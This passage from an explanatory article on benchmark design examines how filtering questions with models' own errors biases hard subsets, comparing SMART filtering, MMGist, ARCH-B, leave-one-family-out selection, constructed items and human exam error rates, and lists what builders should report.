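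The high rank correlation between the original and filtered benchmarks doesn't show that the new ranking is better, because a filter that changed nothing would score a perfect 1. Showing improvement requires an outside standard, and *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) used Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. After filtering, the correlation between 29 models' ARC scores and their Arena ratings rose from 0.783 to 0.845, while removing the same number of questions at random gave 0.774. On MMLU the correlation rose only from 0.764 to 0.776, and on CommonsenseQA it fell slightly, from 0.666 to 0.660.

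The strongest argument for MMGist is probably its first stage, which removed almost twice as many questions as the second. A question that models can answer without the picture doesn't belong in a test of understanding pictures, whatever its difficulty. Goel worries about this kind of shortcut, and removing such questions makes the score easier to interpret.

### Choosing the filter models and the rule

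The safest filter models are ones that nobody needs to rank, such as models their developers are about to retire. If the results table has to include every current model, the builder can filter with models from several companies, so that no single model's weaknesses determine which questions stay.

How many models to use depends on the filtering rule. SMART filtering removed a question as easy only if all seven models answered it correctly and with high confidence. It then put back a random tenth of these questions, and it also removed near-duplicates and questions that models could answer from the options alone. Adding models makes unanimity less likely, so more questions stay. On ARC, the procedure removed 72.9 percent of the questions with four filter models and 68.9 percent with seven. If the rule instead keeps a question only when every model fails it, adding models leaves fewer questions.

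The paper concludes that the method is largely insensitive to the number of models. But similar percentages don't mean that the same questions were removed. The results with six models were also bound to agree with one another, since any two groups of six chosen from seven share at least five models. A builder can check this by counting how many questions two different panels both keep.

Repeated attempts matter because with a single attempt, luck affects which questions are selected. MMGist's second stage used 96 answers per question, eight from each of twelve models. Its threshold also prevents a weakness peculiar to one model from keeping a question in the benchmark on its own. If eleven models always solve a question and the twelfth never does, the average is 91.7 percent and the question is still removed. The main hard subset of *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* would keep that question,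 because any single failure is enough for inclusion.

Even so, all five models from MMGist's first stage appear in its results table. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 28.0 points, the most of any model, and fell four places. Two InternVL models that had started within two points of it lost 22.3 and 25.0. But two other first-stage models, Qwen3.6-35B and Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini, rose in the ranking, so there is no sign of a penalty that affected all five.

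The threshold should depend on the subset's purpose. A builder who wants to save money can reasonably remove only the questions that nearly every model solves nearly every time. One who wants to leave room for improvement can keep only the questions on which at most half of all attempts succeed. Requiring every attempt to fail is the hardest rule to justify, because broken questions are the most likely to meet it and the filter models all start with a score of zero. Whatever the threshold, the builder should fix it before looking at the scores, since choosing it afterward is another way to influence the result.

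### Reviewing the survivors

In *ARCH-B*, two researchers reviewed all 1,013 questions that at most half of the four screening models had solved. They could see how many models had been right, but not which ones or what they had answered, and they could try the question themselves first. They rejected it if either of them judged it unsolvable, if images were duplicated, or if an image was of the wrong type. The more screening models had solved a question, the more likely it was to reach the benchmark:

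| Screening models that were right | Questions reviewed | Questions in the benchmark | Share | Accuracy of the remaining models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 147 | 33 | 22% | 28.7% |
| 1 of 4 | 256 | 77 | 30% | 41.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 610 | 244 | 40% | 59.0% |

Part of the pattern in the fourth column may come from balancing the question types, or from reviewers looking more closely at questions they knew every model had missed.

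Parikh and García del Castillo y López take the last column as evidence that the difficulty doesn't reflect weaknesses specific to the screening models. The column does show that other models find the same questions hard, but 20 of the 22 remaining models come from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, which each supplied a screening model. The other two are Grok models, whose developer didn't supply one. The researchers would also need scores on the discarded questions to calculate a filter penalty. Reviewing the surviving questions doesn't reduce the penalty, since even the sound ones were kept because particular models failed them.

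Reviewing the questions that every model misses is still better than discarding them all. In MMGist's original pool, all twelve models failed 695 questions, and manual checks found defects in only 27.8 percent of them. Discarding all 695 would have removed about 500 apparently sound questions that were among the hardest in the pool.

The developers of Beam, a model from the company Reflection, looked for bad questions by comparing a strong model with a weak one. As described earlier, the rule in the *Beam Model Technical Report* keeps a question if the strong model's solve rate is at least 12.5 points higher, or if the weak model never solves it. How well this works depends on what is wrong with the question. Suppose each model makes eight attempts, so that 12.5 points is a lead of one success:

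| Question | Strong model's true rate | Weak model's true rate | Chance of being kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting but wrong gold answer | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Ambiguous, both models guess the intended reading | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong gold answer that neither model ever gives | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The rule is good at catching wrong reference answers that weak models tend to give. Requiring the strong model to succeed at least once would also catch wrong reference answers that no model tends to give, but it would remove every sound question that the strong model can't solve yet.

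When used to build a benchmark, the rule also distorts the scores of the two models used for filtering. It selects questions on which the strong model did well and the weak model did badly, which raises the strong model's score and lowers the weak model's, so neither model should appear in the results table.

### Leaving out one family at a time

Excluding every filter model from the results is awkward when those are the models people most want to compare. Leave-one-family-out selection allows the builder to keep them. The builder makes a separate hard subset for each model family, using only the failures of models from other families, and scores the family's models on that subset.

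Take an invented pool of 1,000 questions and three families with one model each. To keep luck out of it, assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same question. All three models fail 100 of the questions:

| Family | Score on the full pool | Score on the 100 questions all three failed | Families whose failures choose its subset | Questions in its subset | Score on its subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
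| A | 80% | 0% | B and C | 160 | 37.5% |
| B | 75% | 0% | A and C | 140 | 28.6% |
| C | 70% | 0% | A and B | 125 | 20.0% |

An ordinary filter that keeps only the questions all three models fail gives them the same score. If the filter for each model leaves out results from that model's family, the model's own mistakes don't determine which questions it is scored on.

The three scores still aren't directly comparable, because they come from different questions. The two weaker families were used to select A's subset and the two stronger ones to select C's, so C's questions are harder. This exaggerates A's lead. Comparing each family with an outside model on the same subset helps correct for this. Suppose the outside model scores 35.0 percent on A's subset, 30.0 on B's and 25.6 on C's. A is then 2.5 points ahead of the outside model and C is 5.6 points behind it, so A's lead over C is 8.1 points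 instead of 17.5.

A simpler solution is to compare two families on the questions that a third one failed:

| Comparison | Questions | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | the 300 that C failed | 53.3% and 46.7% |
| A and C | the 250 that B failed | 50.0% and 36.0% |
| B and C | the 200 that A failed | 37.5% and 30.0% |

Each pair of model families now answers the same questions, and the builder used neither family's failures to choose them. With more families, the builder can choose each pair's questions using the failures of all the other families.

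This design needs every model's results on the whole question pool, which the builder will already have for the models used in the filter. It also needs separate model families. If one company builds its model on another company's base model, the two may share weaknesses, so the builder should treat them as one family. Leaving families out doesn't remove broken questions, since all families fail those.

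### Making questions harder without using errors

A builder can avoid self-filtering bias by making hard questions without looking at anyone's mistakes. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* has both an error-selected and a constructed hard subset, so the effect of selecting on errors is visible. The error-selected subset has 245 items that at least one of the paper's seven judges got wrong, and the constructed subset has 139 items that Gemini 2.5 Pro made harder by rewriting the answers.

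In the first three columns of scores, a judge sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, and has to be right both times. The last two columns cover only items in which the worse answer leaves out an essential condition:

| Judge | Both orders, full set | Both orders, error-selected | Both orders, constructed | Omissions, error-selected | Omissions, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.3% | 86.0% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 36.7% |
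| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.6% | 73.4% | 62.6% | 70.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0% | 62.3% | 65.7% | 61.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 63.4% | 66.2% | 56.4% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 25.2% | 51.1% | 64.1% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.3% | 34.7% | 58.3% | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.0% | 14.8% | 38.8% | 62.8% | 51.7% |

Selecting on errors stretched the differences. The gap between the best and worst judge is 34 points on the full set, 71 on the error-selected items and 32 on the constructed ones. The constructed items lowered most judges' scores by 20 to 28 points, so they are harder without making the judges look further apart. (The full set also includes reworded and lengthened answers, which the constructed subset lacks, so this comparison is rough.)

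Rankings for the both-orders test are similar on the two hard subsets. Haiku drops from second to fourth, and the other six keep their order. On items with an invented fact, each of the seven judges has the same rank on both subsets.

The omission results are much less stable. Haiku has the best score on the error-selected items, 11 points above Sonnet, and the worst on the constructed ones, 3 points below Sonnet. These subsets have only 39 and 30 omission items, so the margins of error are about 15 points either way and chance could explain the reversal. The best evidence that Sonnet is weaker at noticing omissions comes from the 523 omission items in the full, unfiltered set. Sonnet is right on 86 percent of them, and the other six judges are right on 92 to 95 percent.

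The constructed subset isn't perfectly neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it and is also one of the judges, though it ranked only third overall. Its rewriting succeeded in 139 of 288 attempts, so its own ability may have influenced which items were included. The two subsets also differ in their mix of errors, with invented facts making up 62 percent of the error-selected items and 28 percent of the constructed ones. Their overall scores are therefore not very comparable, and it is better to compare scores within one type of error.

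### Taking difficulty from human test-takers

In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) used human error rates instead of model results to decide which questions are hard. They collected 664 maths problems from South Korea's university entrance exam for 2014 to 2025. Official error rates are available for 339 of them, based on a national cohort of roughly half a million candidates a year. They label a question hard if more than 75 percent of candidates got it wrong, which gives 78 hard questions.

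These error rates existed before any model attempted the questions, so no model can have a filter penalty. The label also stays valid when new models come out, whereas a difficulty rating based on model answers changes with the models.

The disadvantage is that people and models find different questions hard. The human error rate explained 27 percent of the variation between questions in models' average accuracy when the models answered with little or no reasoning, and 18 percent when they could reason at length. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4 percent of the 339 questions right, so it missed at most two of the 78 hard ones. The best models therefore have little room to improve on questions that most Korean students get wrong.

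*ARCH-B* shows a similar mismatch. Across its 11 question types, the rank correlation between difficulty for humans and difficulty for models was only 0.33. Its human participants, who weren't architects, averaged 35 percent, while the best model averaged 84 percent.

Human error rates therefore work better for describing a benchmark than for making it hard. Park and colleagues use them to find models that solve the hardest questions but fail ones that most people get right, a pattern that would not show up in an overall score. Builders who use exam statistics should also keep the exam's format. In *KCSAT-ML*, the models had to write short answers even to questions that were multiple choice in the exam, which candidates could answer by guessing.

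### What to publish with the subset

Whichever design a builder chooses, readers need eight pieces of information to interpret the scores:

| What to report | What readers can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Every filter model, with its exact version | Which scores the filter lowered, and which tested models count as outside models |
| The full prompts, answer format and tools used in the filter | Whether the questions are hard or only hard to answer with that prompt |
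| The number of attempts and the rule for keeping a question | How large a rebound to expect from luck alone |
| The number of questions left after each stage | How far the filter could have concentrated broken questions, and how rare the surviving kind of question is |
| The filter model's score on a fresh run | Whether a later model has improved on it |
| Scores on the full pool, or on a random sample of it | How far each model's score dropped, and which models are close enough in ability to compare |
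| Outside models' scores on the pool and the subset | How much of the drop is shared difficulty and how much is a filter penalty |
| The error rate found by experts, for kept and rejected questions | What a perfect model would score, and whether the filter or the original pool is to blame for bad questions |

The error rate takes the most work to measure, and builders may be tempted to leave it out. The SMART filtering paper describes a failed attempt to detect wrong gold answers automatically, and warns that wrong answers may make up a larger share of the filtered sets than of the original ones. Wei points out in *Successful language model evals* that a researcher who finds a correct answer marked wrong may dismiss the whole benchmark. OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, after its own analysis found problems with the benchmark.

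Full-pool scores take much less effort to produce. If the pool is too large to run every model on, a random sample of 1,000 questions estimates each model's full-pool score to within about 3 points. The builder should draw that sample before filtering and publish it with the subset, so that people can run later models on both.
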